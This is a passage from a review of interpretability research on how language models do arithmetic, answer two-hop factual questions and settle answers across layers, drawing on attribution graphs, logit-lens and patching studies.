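These accounts mostly seem to describe the same computation at different levels. The waves describe how a model represents numbers, the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them, and the Clock describes the overall result. A neuron for even numbers can use the wave with period 2, and a neuron for results between 150 and 180 can use a long wave. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted sums of waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the connection at a smaller scale, in 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that use these waves to compute a sum. Claude's pathways also fit, since the estimate near 92 corresponds to a long wave and the final 5 to the short ones.

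Some disagreements remain. Zhou and colleagues found that attention layers did most of the computing for remainders, whereas the other two groups found that MLPs do most of the computing. The extra training that Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL on sums may explain the difference. Nikankin and colleagues also consider waves only part of the mechanism. Evidence from Claude supports this view, as the model has features for sums that begin with 9 or 95, and first digits don't repeat at regular intervals.

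The disagreement over whether the models follow a general rule is harder to settle. A rotation would work equally well for every pair of numbers, while a bag of heuristics should work well for some pairs and badly for others. GPT-J's 80.5 per cent accuracy seems to fit the heuristics better, but a noisy rotation could also produce it. To settle the question, researchers would have to find the products of cosines and sines inside a model or show that they are absent.

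In all the accounts, the model computes several partial results in parallel, and these add up in the logits. This is the shared finding that matters most for fast answers. No single partial result is enough to identify the sum, and in Claude, almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers. In all the accounts, some steps must also wait for others, because the model has to bring the numbers together before it can combine them.

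### When the first result is not the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", a line of computer code that checks a calculation, with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "4 + 5" in its attribution graph. By default, these features promote the output 9, which would be right if the prompt asked only for that sum, so adding up the outputs that all active features promote could give the wrong answer. The same features also activate later ones that represent 9 as an intermediate value to be multiplied by 3, and features for the type of expression favour this second use.

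The signal for 27 has to be stronger than the signal for 9, although 9 is a correct result for part of the problem and is available sooner. The model can't reach 27 this way by running more features in parallel, because the multiplication needs the result of the addition, so this is a small case of serial reasoning inside one forward pass. The evidence is weaker than for 36+59, though. Lindsey and colleagues call the graph suggestive, and they don't report an experiment that removes the expression features to see whether the model then outputs 9.

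### Where the method breaks down

Longer sums create a problem that 36+59 doesn't have. Many models write a long number one digit at a time from left to right, but carries move from right to left. In 147+255 = 402, the ones add up to 12 and carry a 1 into the tens. The tens then add up to 10 and carry a 1 into the hundreds, which makes the first digit 4 instead of 3. The model has to account for both carries before it writes that digit.

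Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look only one digit ahead when adding. For the first digit of 147+255, such a model uses the hundreds and tens but not the ones. The tens add up to 9, so the first digit is 3 or 4 depending on whether the ones produce a carry, and the model has to guess. The researchers calculate that this method would get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time with two numbers and 87.8 per cent with four, because larger carries make more cases ambiguous. On two-number sums with one worked example in the prompt, Gemma 7B scored 98.0 per cent and Mistral 7B 97.5 per cent.

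This agreement is less exact than it looks, because the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, and the predicted accuracy is 95 per cent for two numbers and 85 per cent for four. Gemma and Mistral scored above 95 per cent, so they may have some information about the digit after next.

Targeted tests support the basic idea more firmly. Baeumel and colleagues built sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carries. Both models had trouble when the tens added up to 9, whether a carry arrived (246+155) or not (256+142). They did well when the tens produced a carry of their own, so carrying itself was not the difficulty. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answer's digits from the models' activations just before the first digit. The classifiers could read the last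 digit less than 24 per cent of the time at every layer.

Llama 3 8B reads and writes three digits per token, so carries are still a problem, but between three-digit groups rather than single digits. With six-digit numbers, it made more mistakes in the first half of the answer when a carry started two digits to the right of that half.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for the extra accuracy. They gave Qwen3-4B, which also writes one digit at a time, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, and it got 86.3 per cent of digits right. They propose that the model estimates the incoming carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If the next two columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, the quantity is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. A small error in the estimate would not change the carry at 1.51, but it could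 at 0.98 or 1.02.

The model's mistakes followed this pattern, with many near whole numbers and few halfway between them. The best fit put the typical error of the estimate at about 0.05. With that much noise, the formula gives a wrong carry about 16 per cent of the time at 0.95, 2 per cent at 0.9 and almost never at 0.5. The difficult sums in Baeumel and colleagues' tests also have quantities close to a whole number: for the first digit, 1.02 in 147+255 and 0.98 in 256+142. A noisy estimate would do better than chance on sums where the tens add up to 9 but the quantity is further from 1.

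Wen and colleagues also checked which part of the computation fails. They trained one classifier to read the current column's sum from the final layer and another to read the carry, then calculated the digit from the two readings. Accuracy was 96.0 per cent when they replaced the carry reading with the true carry, but 90.5 per cent when they replaced the column reading with the true column sum, so the carry is the weaker part. In a causal test, they pushed activations towards a higher or lower carry, and the digit changed after a much smaller push when the activation was already near a boundary. Most of this evidence comes from the last layer, so it doesn't show where in the network the estimate becomes imprecise.

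Claude adds 36+59 by computing the last digit exactly and the size of the sum approximately. This works as long as the estimate is closer to the correct sum than to any other number with the same last digit. Longer sums need a more precise estimate, and adding more rough estimates in parallel will help only if their errors differ.

These failures don't show that a forward pass has too few layers to handle carries. Models with around 30 layers fail when they need to look just two digits ahead. The tests covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger ones look further. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that training matters. A small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with separators between the digits, learned an explicit representation of the carry. The study's explanation for the difference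 is that large models' training data never required them to learn a systematic way of carrying.

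## How a model answers two-step questions silently (2024 to 2026)

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each step a hop and the entity that connects them, here Texas, the bridge entity. The second hop depends on the result of the first, so a model that gives a direct answer has to fit two serial steps into one forward pass.

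The model could also skip the chain. If Dallas and Austin often appear together in its training text, it may have learned to connect "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin" without representing Texas. A correct answer could come from this shortcut, a silent chain, or both.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. These two branches don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. Together they activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips Texas.

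The researchers then inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the features for Texas and Austin but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model answered with capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the group for naming a capital and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the group for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

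Inhibiting the Dallas features can't distinguish the chain from the shortcut, because both start with Dallas, so the researchers changed the intermediate step, Texas. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas would not favour Sacramento, so the model must have used the state to find the capital. Researchers have since made similar swaps with the J-lens, such as replacing a spider with an ant.

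The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. As in the addition experiments, the inhibited features had negative values, so they counted against "Austin" instead of giving it no support. The chain may therefore look stronger in this experiment than in an undisturbed run.

### Questions that a shortcut can't answer

Other researchers have tried to rule out shortcuts by choosing the questions carefully. For example, a model might correctly answer "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" just because her name often appears near "United States". In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues leave out questions whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in the training text. This is hard to do reliably because the training text is so large.

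Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by making one of the two facts about an invented person, whose name no earlier text could have linked to the answer. They trained Llama 3 8B on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked questions such as what year her favourite language was released.

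The researchers used 17 sets of invented facts like this. The model recalled over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, clearly above chance. It would have scored about 65 per cent if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, so it succeeded in roughly three in ten of those cases.

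This is the cleanest behavioural evidence that a model can take a serial step before giving a direct answer, and it required no intervention on the model's activations. But the test works only because one fact is invented. For a real question like the one about Dallas, the training text may support both the chain and the shortcut, so researchers have to change the bridge entity to find out which one the model used.

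### Where the two hops happen

The Dallas experiment covers a single question. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of chain in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

To test the first hop, they changed the song from, say, "Thriller" to "Superstition" and used the logit lens to check whether "Stevie Wonder" became more likely at the end of the title. To test the second, they slightly changed the activation there to make "Stevie Wonder" more likely, then checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how many prompts passed each test at the best layer. Chance is 50 per cent.

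| Test | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using that information. In the smallest model, 46 per cent of prompts passed both tests, close to the 45 per cent expected if the tests were unrelated (0.71 × 0.64), so this adds little evidence that one hop leads to the other. The second test also records only the direction of a very small change, so a prompt can pass even if the singer has almost no influence on the answer.

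Results varied widely between types of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests on more than 64 per cent of prompts. Questions about the national anthem of the country led by a particular president exceeded that rate in all three models.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where in the network each hop happens. They wrote 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and tested six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer from an incomplete version, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

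They read the activations with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a different prompt and has the model generate a description of it. The prompt here was a list of names with short descriptions, such as "Syria is a country in the Middle East". The method can identify an entity in early layers, where the logit lens often fails.

On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity (such as John Lennon) first appeared at the end of the starting entity's name (such as "Imagine") at layer 8.9 of 32 on average, and the answer (such as Yoko Ono) first appeared at the end of the prompt at layer 13.5. On questions that the model got wrong despite knowing both facts, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2. The bridge entity appeared later on the failed questions in four of the six models. However, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the starting entity's name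 in only 46 per cent of Llama 3 8B's correct cases, so either the method misses many bridge entities or the model often reaches the answer in another way.

Biran and colleagues suggest that the second hop sometimes starts too late. If a model looks up Lennon's wife in layer 10 but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 12, it can't return to layer 10 to do the lookup. To test this, they used a method they called back-patching, in which they copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the rest of the network again. This corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

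These rates are generous because the researchers tried every combination of a later and an earlier layer (496 in a 32-layer model) and counted a question as corrected if any of them worked. Some of those successes may be luck. The result still fits the idea that the models had the necessary facts but ran out of suitable layers. Back-patching helps in much the same way as writing "John Lennon" and starting another forward pass.

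### Facts that a model can state but not use

Running out of layers can't be the only problem. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented both facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on hundreds of such pairs. The models could recall each fact and did well on two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, they scored no better than chance on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

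If training had stored the facts in random layers, about half the pairs would have been in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50 per cent. The researchers also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the early layers on the first facts and only the middle layers on the second, but that didn't help. The model had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

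Balesni and colleagues, who first released this work as *The Two-Hop Curse*, suspected a mismatch in how the model represents the bridge entity. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output the word "Hay", but looking up Hay's birthplace may require the representation it forms when it reads about Hay, which could be quite different.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a version of this idea on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one example, a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan and must then name the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary training, the models could repeat nearly all the new facts but answered only 30 per cent of 213 two-step questions that depended on them. With this and another training method, 25 to 56 per cent of the wrong answers repeated the new fact, such as "Japan" when asked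 for the head of state.

Shi then took the activation that a model produces for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it where the question refers to the person's country. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on fill-in versions of the questions to about 55 per cent, from 21 to 28 per cent depending on the training method. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. In a related test, inserting the right entity in a late layer didn't help, as we would expect if the second hop had already begun without it.

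Shi also made the same replacement in models that had never learned the new facts. This was the Texas-to-California swap on a much larger scale, and it worked on more than half of the questions in each of the three models.

| Model | Two-hop accuracy with its own facts | Answers that followed the inserted entity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 58% |

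These results are the best evidence here that ordinary models use a bridge entity to find an answer, because the experiments cover many questions and change only the intermediate step. The higher figures in the last column also suggest that models often fail because they don't represent the bridge entity clearly enough. But models still failed on about a third or more of the questions when the bridge entity was clear, so the second hop also causes some failures.

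Two other studies point to a similar mismatch. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the lower layers can form the right intermediate representation, but the upper layers have mainly learned to turn it into an output rather than reason further with it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that small synthetic models learned to combine separate facts once their training included examples that map each bridge entity to itself. These examples require the model to connect an entity it reads with the same entity as an output.

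### Correct answers with no visible bridge

Even when a model knows both facts, it may not use them. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models 18 kinds of two-step task, with ten worked examples in each prompt. One task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, so that "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". Another was to give the birth year of a film's director.

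The researchers used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result in Llama 3 3B, considering only items where the model knew every step. On the Spanish task, the English opposite usually appeared before the answer. On the film task, the director's name almost never appeared, even when the model gave the right year. Across all the tasks they analysed, 82 per cent of items showed either a strong sign of the intermediate result or almost none. Whether it appeared had little to do with how accurate the model was on a task.

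The best predictor of whether the model showed an intermediate result was the relation between the input's initial token vectors and the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input's vectors gives a result close to the answer's row for most items. The model tended to show no intermediate result on those tasks, perhaps because it had learned the two steps as a single relation. This association accounted for 65 per cent of the variation between tasks.

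The logit lens can miss an intermediate result that the model did compute, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested for shortcuts by moving activations between tasks. In one test, they took an activation from a prompt asking for the German opposite of one word and inserted it into a prompt asking for the Spanish opposite of another. The Spanish word for the first word's opposite became more likely, so the activation carried the opposite itself and not only the German answer. Effects like this were weaker where the lens had shown no intermediate result. This supports the idea of two mechanisms, although the new answer gained much less than the original one lost.

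The researchers also measured how often models failed to combine steps that they could do separately. On four of the tasks, the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters failed on 72 per cent of such items. The 405-billion-parameter model failed on 39 per cent, no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o failed on 49 per cent, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, failed on 18 per cent. The prompts gave examples without stating the task, so the models also had to infer what it was. When the researchers added an instruction, the failure rate fell more steeply as model size increased.

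### Several bridge entities at once

In all these experiments, the researchers looked for one bridge entity at a time. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, propose that a model activates many candidates at once and carries all of them through the second hop. If asked for the first letter of the colour of a banana, it might activate "yellow", "brown" and "green" to different degrees, and then "y", "b" and "g" in the same order of strength.

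They tested this with 6,547 questions of 14 types about the countries where celebrities were born, such as the first digit of the country's calling code. At each layer, they used the logit lens to get a score for each of 117 countries. They then looked for a matrix Q that would predict the scores of the final answers:

answer scores ≈ Q × country scores

Each type of question has its own matrix, which is the same for every celebrity. In four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the country scores from about two thirds of the way through the network explained, on average, more than half of the variation in the final scores. For calling codes in Llama 2 13B, they explained 86 per cent. On average, the middle-layer scores for countries also predicted the final scores better than the middle-layer scores for the answers themselves did.

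Carrying several candidates forward can change the answer. Suppose a model is asked for the first digit of the calling code of someone's birth country. It is unsure of the country and gives France a hypothetical score of 2.5, the United States 2 and Canada 1.5. If it picked the leading country first, it would choose France and answer 3. But the United States and Canada both use the code 1, so if each country passes its score on to its digit, 1 gets a total of 3.5 and beats 3. The model then answers 1 without deciding between the two countries.

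Shalev and colleagues also found the pattern with 100 made-up names. When they applied the matrices they had fitted to real celebrities, the country scores still explained over 30 per cent of the variation in the answers on average. The names had no real birthplaces, so the model was apparently spreading its guess over several countries and basing its answers on that spread.

This is the strongest evidence for parallel features inside a chain of reasoning, but it is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. An Italian-sounding name might activate "Italy" and "Rome" separately, through two shortcuts, and their scores would rise together even if neither affected the other. A better test would strengthen a weaker candidate, such as Canada, and check whether its answer gains support while the others stay active. The swaps by Lindsey and colleagues and by Shi show that changing a bridge entity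 changes the answer, but they replace one entity with another, so they don't test whether a model uses several at once.

If the proposal is right, activating candidate countries in parallel helps the model handle uncertainty, but a serial step remains because all the countries have to become active before the model can turn them into calling codes.

### Three and four hops

A strict chain should become less reliable with every hop. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops. The table shows each model's success rate on questions for which it could recall every separate fact, calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers they report.

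| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

If Llama 3 had a 59 per cent chance of making each connection between facts, independently of the others, it would answer 35 per cent of three-hop questions and 21 per cent of four-hop ones. It did better than that, particularly on four hops, and so did GPT-J. The longer questions may involve more familiar entities, since the model had to know more facts about them for the questions to be included. Or the model may sometimes skip a hop.

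Liu and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation with Patchscopes. On two-hop questions, Llama 3 produced results in the order expected of a chain. The bridge entity first appeared at the subject at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer appeared at the end of the prompt at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. This order doesn't fit a strict chain, which would have to find the first bridge entity before it could reach the answer.

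The researchers suggest that early layers at the end of the prompt recall likely answers directly, while other positions are still working out the bridge entities. Later attention layers then use both results to select an answer. Patchscopes can be unreliable in early layers, because the model may name a relevant entity by chance, but the four-hop result remained after the researchers filtered out doubtful readings. An answer that appears at layer 4 may be only a good guess. When the researchers replaced early activations at the end of the prompt with ones from a run with noise added to the subject, the right answer became less likely. The effect was larger in the weaker model and on questions with more hops, so early guesses seem to matter most when the step-by-step reasoning is least reliable.

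## At which layer easy and hard answers are settled (2020 to 2026)

If an answer can appear at layer 4 as a good guess, the layer where it first appears is weak evidence of how much computation it required. This is a problem for the version of the parallel-features explanation in which easy answers are complete after fewer layers. Early completion would suggest that easy questions need fewer serial steps, though it would not make the response arrive sooner.

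### When an answer counts as settled

Most of the evidence comes from two ways of reading intermediate layers. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats each layer as if it were the last. The tuned lens, from 2023, first adjusts the activation h with a matrix A and a vector b, which its designers trained separately for each layer:

logit lens: scores = U · norm(h)

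tuned lens: scores = U · norm(Ah + b)

Here U is the unembedding and "norm" is the rescaling step before it. Training chooses A and b so that the scores match the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes early layers much easier to read, but it means the tuned lens estimates the model's final output, which may differ from what the layer has already computed. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the logit lens for this reason in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*.

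With either lens, an answer can be readable before it is settled. Suppose "Paris" leads at layer 12 of 28, "Lyon" overtakes it at layer 16, and "Paris" leads again from layer 20 to the end. "Paris" is readable at layer 12 but settled only at layer 20, and we can't know that it is settled until we have seen the remaining layers. In real models, a correct answer can also lose its lead for good. When Curth and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning on long family-relationship puzzles, the right answer led at some intermediate layers in up to half of the cases. At the last layer it led in only 10 per cent, often because a row of underscores now ranked first. The researchers think the unfamiliar prompt format was partly responsible.

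A typical early-exit system stops at the first layer where the most likely answer's probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) traces the method to papers from 2020 and 2022. A layer can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, which may be why Kaplan's models solved so few problems when they stopped halfway.

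*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested early exit by stopping each model once a layer's scores were similar enough to the final layer's. This favors early exit, because a real system would normally have to run every layer to get those final scores. For each model, the researchers chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most computation while lowering accuracy by no more than five percentage points. The table shows the share of layers skipped.

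| Model | General-knowledge test (MMLU) | School maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so saving 0.18 per cent means skipping one layer about every 17 tokens. The amount skipped depended more on the model than on the task. In Pythia-12B, whose developers released copies from different stages of training, the middle layers became less similar to the last layer as training went on.

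These models weren't trained to stop early, unlike some other systems, which add and train extra output layers to do so. An answer may therefore be present at layer 20 in a form that the model's own unembedding can't decode. Still, the results give little support to the idea that modern models settle most easy tokens early and do little in the remaining layers.

### From common words to the right word

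Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, because a common word is the best guess when there is almost no context to use. Those ten tokens make up only about a third of the model's final predictions, and about 80 per cent of these early top-ranked tokens were no longer ranked first at the last layer.

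The lens might be producing these common words, since it is trained to match the final output and common words are a good guess when a layer provides little information. To check, the researchers trained a new lens in which the word "the" counted a thousandth as much as usual. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. However, *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) points out that a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper calls the publicly released lenses severely undertrained. Gupta and colleagues used those lenses for their main results, so the exact layers could change with better ones.

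The next table gives the average layer at which the model's eventual output first became the top-ranked token. Both models have 32 layers, and the figures for facts cover only correct answers.

| Token produced | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | about 20 | about 20 |
| One-token factual answer | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | 25 | 25 |

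In three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Once "New" is in the text, the rest is easier to predict. Longer answers took more layers on average than one-token answers when the models were right, but not when they were wrong, so length alone doesn't explain the extra depth.

"Paris" becomes the top prediction about halfway through Pythia-6.9B and nearly two thirds of the way through Llama 3 8B. If it is typical of one-token factual answers, models do not settle even the factual questions people find easy in their early layers. This fits the evidence that enriching the subject's representation takes several layers.

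The early lead of "the" is also weaker evidence of easy processing than it seems. A layer that predicts "the" most of the time will be right whenever the next word is "the". Chance matches can't fully explain the lead, though, because the researchers found a similar pattern when they recorded the layer from which each token stayed the top prediction.

When Pythia-6.9B answers a multiple-choice question, the letters A, B, C and D rise to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network. In the second half, the top-ranked letter keeps changing. To test this without the lens, Gupta and colleagues took an activation from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it at the same layer in a run on a multiple-choice question. After an early insertion the model still answered with a letter, but after a later one it answered "positive" or "negative". The form of the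 answer is thus fixed around the middle of the network, before the model has chosen between the options.

### Whether harder problems use later layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied what layers contribute to later computation, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B. In one experiment, they skipped a single layer and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect on later layers, while skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect, and almost none on the processing of later tokens. The second-half layers still mattered for the token the model was about to produce. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the scores for the next token, using information the first half has already gathered.

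Another experiment replaced the activation at one token's position with an average activation, one layer at a time. If this makes no difference from layer 16 onwards, the model has finished using that position by layer 16. On an arithmetic problem with several steps, Llama 3.1 8B stopped using each number at about the same layer, near the middle of the network. A model that worked through the steps in order would have needed the numbers for the last step until a later layer than the others.

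To compare many problems, they calculated a depth score:

depth score = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + 3·e₃ + …) / (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …)

Here e₁ is the effect of skipping layer 1 on the processing of later tokens, and the other terms are defined the same way for the other layers. If only layers 10, 20 and 30 had an effect, with sizes 3, 2 and 1, the score would be 16.7. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of hops in factual questions. With only 20 examples at each level, the test could have missed a small increase.

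Hu, Zhou and Zhang reached the same conclusion with other measures in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025). One measure was the layer at which the difference between the logit lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities falls below half its maximum. The table gives this layer for two 64-layer models, one of which was trained further on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

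| Model | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| The same model trained on R1's reasoning | 58 | 55 | 57 |

The easiest task has the highest figure in both rows, and training on long reasoning did not move the change to later layers. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is unstable. For one small model, it gave layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on competition maths.

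Gupta and colleagues' results are mostly compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues. The depth score counts effects on later tokens, so it leaves out the late refinement of the current token, which the tuned lens tracks. A hard maths problem may also contain few tokens that are hard to produce in a single pass, because its written solution is largely ordinary words and small calculations. But the two papers describe the model in conflicting ways. Gupta and colleagues say that complexity drives depth use, while Csordás and colleagues say that the model uses a fixed amount of computation for every problem. Gupta and colleagues' evidence comes from differences between tokens, which don't show that the model uses more layers when a whole problem is harder.

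### Puzzles with one-word answers

Averages over long answers could hide an effect of difficulty, so Curth and colleagues used puzzles with a one-token answer. A puzzle might say that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister called Elizabeth, then end with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The puzzles had between two and ten family links, with 100 puzzles of each length.

In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to emerge at the same layer for short and long stories. In Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters, and Phi-4-reasoning, the answer emerged several layers earlier for short stories. This is the best evidence that some pretrained models reach easier answers earlier. However, the models also got fewer of the long stories right, and when accuracy stays low, its rise can look later than it is.

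The researchers also changed one relationship in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and patched activations to find out when that information moved through the network. In longer stories, the information left its original position at earlier layers. It also reached the end of the prompt earlier on average when the stories were made up mainly of siblings, but not when they had a wider mix of relationships. The models seem to handle extra links partly by starting to combine them sooner, which would not show up in a measure of when the answer settles.

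Training can make depth depend more clearly on difficulty. When Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, answers to longer stories emerged in later layers. These models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models trained with a lighter method that changed only the attention parts kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but their answers emerged at about the same depth whatever the length. Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps, whereas further training of a Llama model mostly did not produce this effect. The transformer design therefore allows depth to vary with difficulty, but training on general text may leave few layers free for it.

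Clearer differences appear in other kinds of model. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found that models that predict from tables of data settle later when the task is harder. Looped models can keep refining a token until it stops changing. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports that in one such model the median token had stopped changing by the sixth loop, while about 10 per cent of tokens were still changing at the average number of loops used in training.

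### Late changes in reasoning models

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use late changes in a model's predictions to measure effort in reasoning models. At each layer, they compare the logit lens's probabilities with the final ones. They call the first layer where the difference falls below a threshold the "settling depth", and if it lies in roughly the last 15 per cent of layers, they call the token a "deep-thinking token". This measure would count a token as settled even if the probabilities moved apart again in later layers.

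In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" usually settled in early layers, while the results after an equals sign settled in late ones. The answer, 13, settled late when it first appeared and progressively earlier as the model repeated it. The depth varied within a single response because copying a number takes less work than finding it.

The researchers then sampled 25 responses to each question in three sets of competition maths problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. They tested eight versions of GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. Responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens were more often correct (an average correlation of 0.69), while longer responses were less often correct (−0.59). The researchers calculated these correlations by sorting the responses into five groups and comparing the groups' average accuracy, so each correlation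 rests on only five points and is less impressive than it looks.

The share also helped select responses. With GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers started 48 responses per question, continued only the half with the highest share in the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, this gave 94.7 per cent accuracy, against 92.7 for a vote among all 48, with about half the computation. But a full response averaged about 6,400 tokens, so the first 50 can hardly show how much work the solution will take, and the measure may instead reflect something about how a response begins.

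None of this tests whether answers to harder questions contain more deep-thinking tokens. The link with accuracy doesn't suggest it either, since models are usually more accurate on easy questions.

### Hesitation in people and models

People hesitate over some easy-looking questions because a wrong answer comes to mind first. Asked for the capital of Illinois, many think of Chicago before Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for something similar in 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. At each layer they used the logit lens to calculate

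Δ = log p(Springfield) − log p(Chicago)

A positive Δ means the layer favours the right answer. Their "change of mind" score measures how far the model moves away from its strongest preference for the wrong answer, counting only the part of the recovery below zero. If Δ falls to −2 and ends at 1, the score is 2. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which Δ stays at or above zero.

With a tempting rival such as Chicago, OLMo 2 13B on average favoured the wrong city in the middle layers and the right one in later layers. GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B favoured the right one throughout. Across all the models, answers settled in later layers when there was a tempting rival. A tempting rival also made the shift from the wrong answer to the right one larger for capitals and for classifying animals (a whale looks like a fish), but not for logic problems or for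 sentences that went against gender stereotypes. Medium-sized models shifted most.

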